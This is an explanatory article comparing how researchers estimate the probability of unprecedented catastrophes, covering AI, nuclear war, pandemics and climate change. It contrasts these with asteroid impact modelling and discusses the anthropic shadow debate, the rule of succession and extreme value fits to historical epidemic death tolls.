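# Why unprecedented catastrophes are hard to model: AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change compared

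## What does it mean to model a catastrophe that has never happened?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some researchers set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation and others at extinction, so a probability means little unless the reader knows which threshold it refers to.

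Governments want probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes, as they do for floods, to decide how much to spend on prevention and which danger to spend it on first. They can count past floods, but for each of the four risks compared here, the outcome that matters most has never happened.

Nuclear weapons have killed people in war twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when only one country had them. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full nuclear war. Pandemics recur throughout history, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but no pandemic in the modern world has killed a large share of humanity, whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or a weapon. The climate is already warming, but no human society has lived through the conditions that warming far above the central projections would bring. The fears about artificial intelligence (AI)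 are that people will lose control of very capable systems or that someone will use such systems for mass killing, and neither has happened.

### What the probability of such an event can mean

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) separates two notions of probability. On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. On the Bayesian view, it is a degree of belief. One starts with a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. A catastrophe that has never happened has no frequency of its own, so any probability given for it has to be a degree of belief, though the frequencies of other events may inform it. In most sciences the choice of prior hardly matters, because the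 data soon outweigh it. For unprecedented catastrophes the data are sparse, and as Beard and colleagues point out, the prior then has a disproportionate influence on the answer.

A second distinction is between chance variation and lack of knowledge. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, and knowing more about the die doesn't change that. If the die might be loaded, we are also unsure what the odds are, but a few hundred throws would remove that doubt. Estimates of catastrophe involve both kinds of uncertainty, and lack of knowledge is usually the larger part. Lack of knowledge includes model uncertainty, the chance that the model or argument behind an estimate is wrong.

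Anyone who estimates risk from past cases has to choose a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to the new one to count. They also have to assume stationarity, meaning that the process producing the events stays the same over time, so old data still apply. And they have to decide how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, probability falls so slowly with size that a few extreme events can account for most of the total harm.

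The estimated probability of an extreme catastrophe can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. In a made-up example, half of the events that kill at least one million people kill more than two million. Both a power law and an exponential distribution can fit this. Under the power law, doubling the death toll halves the share of events that exceed it, while under the exponential, every additional million deaths halves that share. The share of events that kill more than three million is then a third under the power law and a quarter under the exponential, a difference too small to detect in a short record. For more than a hundred million deaths, the power law gives one event in a hundred, and the exponential gives less than one in 10<sup>29</sup>. Researchers have used both distributions. Beard and colleagues cite work that assumes a power law for deaths from biological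 attacks, and other work that assumes an exponential distribution for deaths from pandemic influenza.

### Three routes to a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor list three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate: extrapolating from records, deriving it from theory, and using judgement.

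Insurers price a driver's risk by extrapolating from the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data set might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the eurozone. One could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and no rule determines which class of events is the right comparison.

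Theory can supply a probability without any record of the event. Beard and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Real cases tend to combine theory with records. An analyst treats the unprecedented event as the last step in a chain of more ordinary events, uses data to estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, and multiplies these probabilities. The arithmetic is simple, but the results can be very unstable. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

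The remaining method is judgement, in which the analyst asks one or more informed people for a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is not an independent method, because a judgement needs a basis in records or theory like any other estimate, and calling it subjective only spares the forecaster from stating that basis. They see a symptom of this problem in forecasts of extinction from AI, which differ by orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that other sciences use expert opinion successfully under uncertainty, and that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably. The disagreement is about whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to events unlike any the forecaster has been scored on.

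### Asteroid impacts, where modelling works

Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception to their scepticism, for asteroid impacts. Nobody has witnessed an impact with global effects, but astronomers can usefully estimate how often one occurs because they have a long record of small impacts, a relation between size and frequency, and well-tested physics.

| Size of body | Example | Average interval between impacts | Source |
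|---|---|---|---|
| A few metres | Fireballs that US government sensors detect | Several a year | Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam* |
| About 20 m | Chelyabinsk, Russia, 2013 | 50 years | Boslough |
| Uncertain; several megatons of energy | Tunguska, Russia, 1908 | 500 years | Boslough |
| Over 140 m | None witnessed | About 20,000 years | Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3* |
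| Over 1 km | None witnessed | About 640,000 years | Nesvorný and colleagues |
| About 10 km | Chicxulub, 66 million years ago | 100 million years | Boslough |

The regularity in the table has a physical cause. When a large asteroid breaks up, its fragments have more total surface area than the original asteroid and a higher total chance of further collisions, which break them into even smaller pieces. Boslough explains that over billions of years, these collisions produce a power-law distribution of sizes.

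The number of near-Earth bodies falls with size at a rate that varies, so astronomers need more than the trend in small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that about 6.5 million near-Earth bodies are wider than 10 metres, and that below 50 metres the count falls by a factor of roughly 300 to 600 for each tenfold increase in diameter. Extending that slope to one kilometre would give between 16 and 65 bodies, but they estimate 830, give or take 60. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025), a study of fireballs from bodies between centimetres and metres across, also reports a broken power law, meaning one whose slope changes partway along.

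A census of near-Earth objects fixes the upper end. Nesvorný and colleagues started from more than 15,000 objects that the Catalina Sky Survey, a telescope programme in Arizona, detected between 2013 and 2022. Telescopes miss many small and faint objects, so the team simulated objects on every kind of orbit, worked out what share the survey would have detected, and corrected the count. A small bright rock can look the same as a large dark one, so they used infrared measurements of 428 objects to convert brightness into diameter. They estimated that about 20,000 objects are wider than 140 metres. Each has roughly a two in a thousand chance of hitting the Earth in any million years, so together they should produce about 40 to 50 impacts in that time, or one about every 20,000 years.

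Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure by another method in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. Six undergraduates generated five million simulated objects and followed them for 150 simulated years with NASA's orbit calculator. Three hit the Earth. Scaled to the real population, that means one impact of a body over 140 metres every 11,000 years. The figure is rough because one more or one fewer hit would move it to about 8,000 or 17,000. Nugent and colleagues also compared estimates going back to 1941 and called them roughly constant. This slightly overstates their agreement, since the highest is fifty times the lowest, but a figure from 1958 almost matches those of 2021 and 2024, despite decades of new discoveries. Any large unknown population would have to have escaped every survey so far.

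The calculation is weaker for catastrophes than for impacts. Boslough recounts the first quantitative assessment, which Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in 1994. They put the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter between 0.5 and 3 kilometres and assumed that any larger object would kill a quarter of humanity. That sixfold range in diameter means a range of about two hundredfold in mass, and so in energy at a given speed. Researchers have data from nuclear tests, volcanic eruptions and ancient impacts, but Nugent and colleagues concede that models of the global effects are hard to validate. Boslough adds that newer simulations may lower the threshold.

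Impact rates are also uncertain. For bodies over 10 metres, Nesvorný and colleagues calculate one impact every 40 years, while observed fireballs suggest one every 10 years, a mismatch they call a problem. Long-period comets are less well counted than asteroids and can arrive three times as fast, which gives them nine times the energy for the same mass. Even so, the rate of large asteroid impacts is uncertain only by small factors, and the researchers know where most of that uncertainty comes from.

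Chapman and Morrison calculated an average of a few thousand deaths a year from asteroid impacts, although there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Nearly all of that average comes from impacts so rare that almost no century will see one. This is tail risk, the risk from rare, extreme outcomes at the end of a distribution. After the sky surveys of recent decades, Boslough puts the figure at about 100 a year. Any given asteroid either is or is not on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The surveys lowered the estimate without changing any asteroid's course, because most of the probability reflected ignorance about which asteroids were out there.

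### What the other four risks lack

Of the four risks, pandemics have the best record of smaller cases, but the conditions that produce them keep changing. Beard and colleagues cite the argument that past outbreaks may understate the present danger, because people now travel more, live in larger cities and keep animals in factory farms. They also cite the argument that older data on laboratory accidents may overstate the danger, because safety standards have improved. The historical record can't show how large either correction should be.

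Climate change has the best theory of the four because, like asteroid impact, it rests on physics. But the worrying outcomes lie outside the range in which models have been tested against measurements of a modern climate. Nuclear war has no tested theory, and there have been no small nuclear wars to scale up from. Analysts use crises and near misses (events that could have led to catastrophe but did not) instead. A long run without nuclear war sets only a loose upper limit on the yearly risk.

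AI is in the worst position on both counts. Narayanan and Kapoor list the reference classes people have tried: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, and conclude that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to guide public policy. They ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each figure, not to stop publishing. Poor evidence is as much a reason to distrust a very low estimate as a high one.

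Unlike asteroid forecasts, forecasts of the four risks can also change the behaviour that produces the risk. An asteroid's orbit stays the same unless people deliberately change it, and they would do so openly, so modellers can work out the natural impact rate first and add the human response afterwards. For example, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), an international advisory group of space agencies would start to assess space missions once an object larger than 50 metres had more than a 1 per cent chance of impact within 50 years. With war, disease, emissions and AI, human behaviour is part of the process, and a frightening estimate may prompt the measures that make it false. Climate scientists partly get round this by giving separate results for different emission paths. Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as assuming that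 people will go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future danger, though they note that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

### The Beard, Rowe and Fox survey

Researchers have produced numbers despite these difficulties. Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply the method, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication.

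| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects from past events or a short chain of them | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Maps the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
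| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but lets the failures depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuses climate, epidemic or astronomical models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Takes one person's estimate | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many estimates | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Gives better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
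| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, or has them compare reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Reads the odds from trades | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, and the raters were less sure of some than of others. No method was clearly best, though Bayesian networks, adapted large models and enhanced solicitation rated highest overall. All three are hard to use. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source that discussed AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

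Beard and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at researchers, who keep circulating poorly made estimates even when better ones exist, and who leave out their uncertainty because admitting it makes them look less credible. They recommend more structured work with experts, especially on AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a good example because its authors state how likely a finding is and, separately, how confident they are in it.

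Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the probability of a catastrophe is the chance that the initial event happens multiplied by the chance that its harm then passes the threshold that defines a catastrophe. The two need different kinds of study because the second depends on how survivors cope. Asteroid research, for example, has a good estimate of the chance of an impact but a doubtful one of what follows. Baum also observed that the methods rated as giving the best results were the hardest to use. He questioned how often anyone needs the probability, since a measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

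In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that rigour and ease of use trade off against each other, but thought the field could still easily improve both. They were also concerned that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement as well as a description. Two analysts who agree on every fact about an event might then still disagree on whether it counts as one.

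## What does a record with no catastrophe in it tell us?

The simplest evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe is the number of years that have passed without one. Statisticians have two standard rules for estimating a yearly probability from that number. The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the rule of succession gives an average estimate.

### Eighty years without nuclear use

If an event has the same probability, p, every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely, so the upper limit is the value for which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so np ≈ 3 and the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 3/n.

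No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. This record puts a 95 per cent upper limit of 3.7 per cent on the yearly probability of nuclear use, because at that probability 80 years without use would happen only one time in twenty. At 1 per cent a year it would happen 45 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent a year, 92 per cent of the time. A record like this can therefore rule out high yearly probabilities, but it is little help in distinguishing between low ones.

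An average estimate needs a prior belief about p. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is like placing a mark at random on a line of length 1 and letting p be its distance from the left end. Each year is then another random point on the line, and the year has an event if its point lands to the left of the mark. After n years without an event, all n points lie to the right of the mark. The mark and the points divide the line into n + 2 gaps, and next year's point is equally likely to land in any of them. Only one gap lies to the left of the mark, so the chance of an event next year is 1/(n + 2). If k of the n years had events, the chance is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as the rule of succession.

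For 80 quiet years the rule gives 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent a year. It also gives a chance of 81/181 that the next 100 years will be quiet, so the chance of at least one use is 55 per cent. Compounding 1.2 per cent over a century would give 71 per cent, but that treats the yearly probability as known. It may be much lower, and each further quiet year would make the low values more credible.

A uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds, because a belief spread evenly over p is not spread evenly over the odds or over the average waiting time between events. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that leads to the same answer whichever of these quantities one uses. It puts more weight near 0 and 1, so that before any evidence there is a 6 per cent chance that p is below 1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the uniform prior. The estimate becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1).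 For 80 years without a use, that is about 0.6 per cent a year, and the chance of at least one use in the next 100 years falls to 33 per cent.

Both calculations use the same record, so the whole difference comes from the prior. With 40 heads in 100 coin tosses, the two priors give almost identical estimates, 40.2 and 40.1 per cent. With no events, one estimate is about twice the other, and it stays so as the record lengthens. After 800 quiet years they would be 0.12 and 0.06 per cent. This is because the uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary event to the record and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one, and there are no real events to outweigh them. Neither prior describes what an informed person would have believed in 1946, since both start with even odds that p is above one half.

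The choice of years can matter even more than the choice of prior.

| Record | 95% upper limit per year | Mean per year, uniform prior | Mean per year, Jeffreys prior | At least one use in 100 years, uniform | At least one use in 100 years, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2025, no use in 80 years | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 55% | 33% |
| 1945–2025, one year with use in 81 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 80% | 70% |
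| 2007–2025, no use in 19 years | 14.6% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 83% | 60% |

A count that starts in 1946 leaves out 1945, the only year in which a country used nuclear weapons in war. A count that starts in 2007 covers only the years since North Korea's first test brought the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. There is a case for each starting point, because the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, and conditions have changed. In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear-armed state and had a handful of bombs. The world's stockpile passed 60,000 warheads in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. Nobody knows whether a year of American monopoly is similar enough to a year with nine armed states for both to count as trials of the same thing.

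Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only the use of at least one weapon, which might not lead to a global catastrophe. It also leaves out the near misses of those 80 years, because it is based only on whether a weapon went off.

### The anthropic shadow

Both rules treat the past as a fair sample. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that the past isn't a fair sample for the worst disasters, because a disaster that had ended humanity or its ancestors would have left nobody to observe it. They called this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow, and claimed that it makes people underestimate the risk of such disasters.

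In their simplest model, a disaster has probability P of striking during some past period, and observers have probability Q of surviving it. The probability that observers find the disaster in their past is then PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Suppose there are a thousand planets, with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. The disaster strikes 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those. Observers also live on the 500 planets that escaped. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or about 9 per cent, therefore have the disaster in their past, although it struck half of all the planets.

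Ćirković and colleagues divided the true probability of a disaster by the probability that survivors would infer from their record, and got 5.5. For a disaster that observers survive nine times in ten, the same calculation gives only 1.06, so the anthropic shadow could hardly distort the 80-year record of nuclear use. The ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. They concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

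Ćirković and colleagues expected the bias to matter most for hazards such as supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency geologists estimate largely from traces on Earth. Estimates of asteroid impacts are largely free of it because they now rest more on telescope surveys than on craters. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had offered a well-known reassurance about particle accelerators: cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at energies far above those of any accelerator, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues objected that any observers on Earth would find that it had survived, however dangerous such collisions were.

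### Thomas's objection and the replies to it

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. Thomas points out that the 9 per cent is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. But someone who studies the geological record knows what they have found and wants to work out P.

In a simple example, the inhabitants of a planet look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. Life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving any eruption, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Life had a 0.14 per cent chance of lasting eleven periods at the higher rate and a 39 per cent chance at the lower rate, so their survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. But among planets where life has lasted, a record with exactly one eruption is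 about four times as likely at the higher rate, because most planets where life survived a high rate were lucky and had few eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues described this second effect. Together, the two effects favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio.

Thomas shows that this cancellation holds in general, so the observed frequency is a sound guide to the true rate when the record is long enough. He sees the opposite view as a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when interpreting a test result without considering how likely the disease was before the test.

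Thomas also explains why the shadow seems convincing. A woman who catches only big fish in a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that it has no small fish. He argues that human existence is like the second case, because the chance that people would exist depends on how often fatal disasters happen.

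To test whether an observer's own survival matters, Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where life faces no risk of extinction. Only Jill could have found that life on Earth had died out, but both know the same history of eruptions and both know that Jack exists. The only relevant thing that Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Thomas sees no way for that to be evidence about the eruption rate, so if Jill can take the record at face value, Jack can too.

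Thomas expects critics to contest the step concerning the number of people who ever live, which also depends on disasters. Some philosophers accept the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who ever exist. On that view, someone who discovers which person they are should favour histories with fewer people, and so histories that end early. The doomsday argument uses this reasoning to infer the chance of extinction from humanity's place in its own history. Beard and colleagues report that its users' estimates range from a chance below 2.5 per cent that humanity will fail to last another 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance that it won't survive the next century. Thomas replies to such critics that ordinary reasoning about known chances shouldn't require a theory of what people should believe when they have no idea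 who they are.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post by Toby Crisford, argued that the two effects cancel. In a discussion there about Russian roulette, a player survives without knowing how dangerous the gun is, and concludes that it is probably the safer kind. A species that survives should likewise be able to conclude that its planet is probably one of the safer ones.

Readers tested Thomas's version in the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post with the same title as the paper. Will Howard imagined a player who draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. After many draws, the player can draw once more or accept a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Every player still alive has seen no red balls, so they will all think red is rare and draw again, whatever the jar contains. Howard took this to show a bias, but withdrew the objection after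 thinking it through and simulating the game. Survivors come mostly from jars with few red balls, and ordinary Bayesian updating already allows for that.

Lukas Finnveden found a small effect that remains if there are several inhabited planets and one accepts the self-sampling assumption. In his example with two planets, people start out considering a 50 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe equally likely. Survivors should then give the higher risk a probability of 38.5 per cent, rather than the 35.7 per cent that ordinary updating would give. Another commenter, Trammell, traced such gaps to the doomsday argument, which raises belief in the higher risk before anyone has survived anything. Both thought that a stronger shadow might return if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of a civilisation's history, but Trammell knew of nobody who had defended such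 a rule.

The wider theory is still unsettled. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection effects call for the same reasoning whether or not observers are involved, while *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes a new rule for drawing inferences from one's own existence. On disaster rates, Thomas has the stronger argument. The original paper is still right that someone who has never seen a fatal eruption and sets its probability at zero will underestimate it, but this has nothing to do with observer selection effects. Someone who has seen no rain for a month and concludes that it never rains makes the same mistake. In both cases, Trammell suggests starting from a prior and lowering the estimate as time passes without the event, which is what the rule of succession does.

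### How long *Homo sapiens* has lasted

The record of human survival is much longer than the nuclear one. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to put an upper limit on the yearly probability of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. They then calculated how much less likely humanity's survival would be at each possible rate than at a rate of one in a hundred million a year. The table gives the rates at which survival becomes ten times and a million times less likely.

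| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly limit, survival ten times less likely | Yearly limit, survival a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

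Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species might need a long time to develop science, so that anyone able to study its record would find a long one. They modelled this delay in four ways. If science depends on a single chance step, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would find a short record. The limits fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. The team found that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

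Thomas thinks even this correction is unnecessary. The models assume that humans lasted long enough to do science, but that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, he gets the original limits again, even in the fixed-time model. The dispute therefore makes little practical difference to the limits unless one both rejects Thomas's argument and believes that science develops on an almost fixed timetable.

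Other species provide a check that depends much less on human survival. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a single species. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, had a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. All of these rates fall within the limits for *Homo sapiens*.

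Most volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material would not end the species. One estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, which is more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 would allow if each one caused extinction. Ćirković and colleagues thought that the Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, might have cut humanity to around 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and that most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at that time.

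The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the period. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 of the past 200,000 years, and *Extinction of the human species* argues that further technological breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. By the rule of three, surviving for 200,000 years limits the risk of natural extinction to about 1 in 67,000 a year. Surviving for 80 years with nuclear weapons limits the risk of extinction from them only to 3.7 per cent a year, about 2,500 times as much. For a ten-year-old technology, the limit would be 26 per cent a year.

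Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. As an illustration, they take President Kennedy's guess that the odds of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk of extinction that year would then have been more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000, but no record supports the one-in-a-thousand figure.

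The bound is still somewhat useful for natural dangers that modern life has made worse, such as disease. For natural disease to have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have raised the old risk more than 14-fold, or more than 870-fold if the limit from the whole genus *Homo* applies.

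## Can the record of smaller pandemics predict the largest one?

Pandemics leave more evidence than nuclear wars because most of them are small. Historians have estimated the death tolls of dozens of epidemics, and researchers have used those figures to estimate how likely a far larger one is. Their main tool is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes, because the average sea level is a poor guide to the highest level a dyke must hold back.

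### How the shape of the tail drives the answer

An analyst chooses a high threshold, sets aside every event below it and fits a curve to the rest. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. For a large class of distributions, the events above a high enough threshold nearly follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller events look like. The shape of the curve depends on a number called ξ (the Greek letter xi). If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. If it is zero, the tail is exponential. If it is positive, the far tail is a power law, which in its simplest form is

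P(X > x) = (x/x<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>

Here X is the size of an event, x<sub>0</sub> is the threshold and α is 1/ξ. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

| α | Chance that an event above the threshold is over 1,000 times the threshold | Mean size, in multiples of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite |
| 0.71 | 1 in 135 | Infinite |
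| 0.62 | 1 in 72 | Infinite |

The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. When α is 1, events twice as large are half as common, so each doubling of size adds the same amount to the mean, and sizes have no upper limit. When α is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before. The average of a finite record is always finite, but it doesn't settle on a value as the record grows, and it jumps whenever a new largest event occurs.

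### Cirillo and Taleb on 2,500 years of epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for over 80 per cent of the deaths. If the underlying distribution had a finite mean, the largest event's share of the total should shrink towards zero as the record grows, but it doesn't, and the Black Death alone still accounts for 39 per cent.

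Taken at face value, this suggests an infinite mean, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with the limit by stretching the scale. They replaced each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll that counts and H is the world population, 7.7 billion. For the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths, the stretched value is only about 1 per cent higher. For a disease that killed half of humanity it would be 5.3 billion instead of 3.85 billion, and for one that killed 99 per cent it would be about 35 billion. The stretched scale has no upper limit, so they could fit an ordinary power-law tail to it and then convert the results back to real deaths.

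The best fit used the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. It gave a ξ of 1.62, so α is about 0.62. After converting back, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a mean death toll of 20.1 million for such epidemics, compared with the recorded mean of 13.9 million.

Their estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.52, which makes the predicted frequency of the largest epidemics very uncertain. At the central value, about 1 in 90 epidemics above the threshold would kill more than a billion people. If the curve's other parameter stays the same, the figure is about 1 in 540 when ξ is one standard error lower and about 1 in 35 when it is one standard error higher.

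The curve also describes only how large epidemics are, not how often they come. Of the 25 epidemics above the threshold, 12 began after 1800. If large epidemics come at their average rate over the whole 2,500 years, the central curve gives about a 1 per cent chance per century that one kills over a billion people. At the rate since 1800, the chance is about 6 per cent.

Because old death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb refitted the curve to 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20 per cent, and to another 10,000 with between one and seven epidemics left out. The fitted ξ stayed above 1 throughout. They also report similar results with the lowest and highest published tolls. But 20 per cent is small compared with the range of published estimates, which run from 25 million to 100 million for the Plague of Justinian and from 17 million to 100 million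 for the 1918 influenza. COVID-19 was added to the list in April 2020 with 133,500 deaths, too few to count in the tail, and had killed over 3.5 million people by the summer of 2021.

Cirillo and Taleb argued that nobody should compare pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls, which can't multiply in the same way. They also argued that governments should never base precautions on compartmental models, the standard models in epidemiology. These models divide a population into groups such as the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and calculate how people move between them. In their view, the inputs are so uncertain that no average or single forecast from such a model can justify reassurance.

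### Marani and colleagues on a changing rate

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They excluded later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments ended many of them, and they wanted to describe epidemics that medicine didn't stop. They had death tolls for 182. Another 108 were known only to have killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105, only the timing and duration were known.

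The team measured intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world population. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Intensity has no fixed upper limit, because the same number of deaths can happen in a shorter time, so the team did not need to stretch the scale. The fit gave a ξ of 1.40, or an α of about 0.71.

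They assumed that this curve stays the same over time but let the number of epidemics per year vary, because it varied ninefold in their data. If each epidemic has a probability P of staying below some intensity, n epidemics in a year will all stay below it with probability P<sup>n</sup>. They averaged P<sup>n</sup> over the years in each 20-year period and subtracted the result from 1 to get the chance that a year's worst epidemic exceeds that intensity.

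On the fitted curve, any one epidemic has roughly a 0.35 per cent chance of reaching the intensity of 1918. Around 1918 there were about three new epidemics a year, so the yearly chance was 1.1 per cent, or one such event every 91 years. Between 2000 and 2019 there were fewer new epidemics, which lengthened the interval to 400 years. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years. Marani and colleagues thought environmental change could triple the current rate of disease emergence within decades, which would shorten the interval to 127 years.

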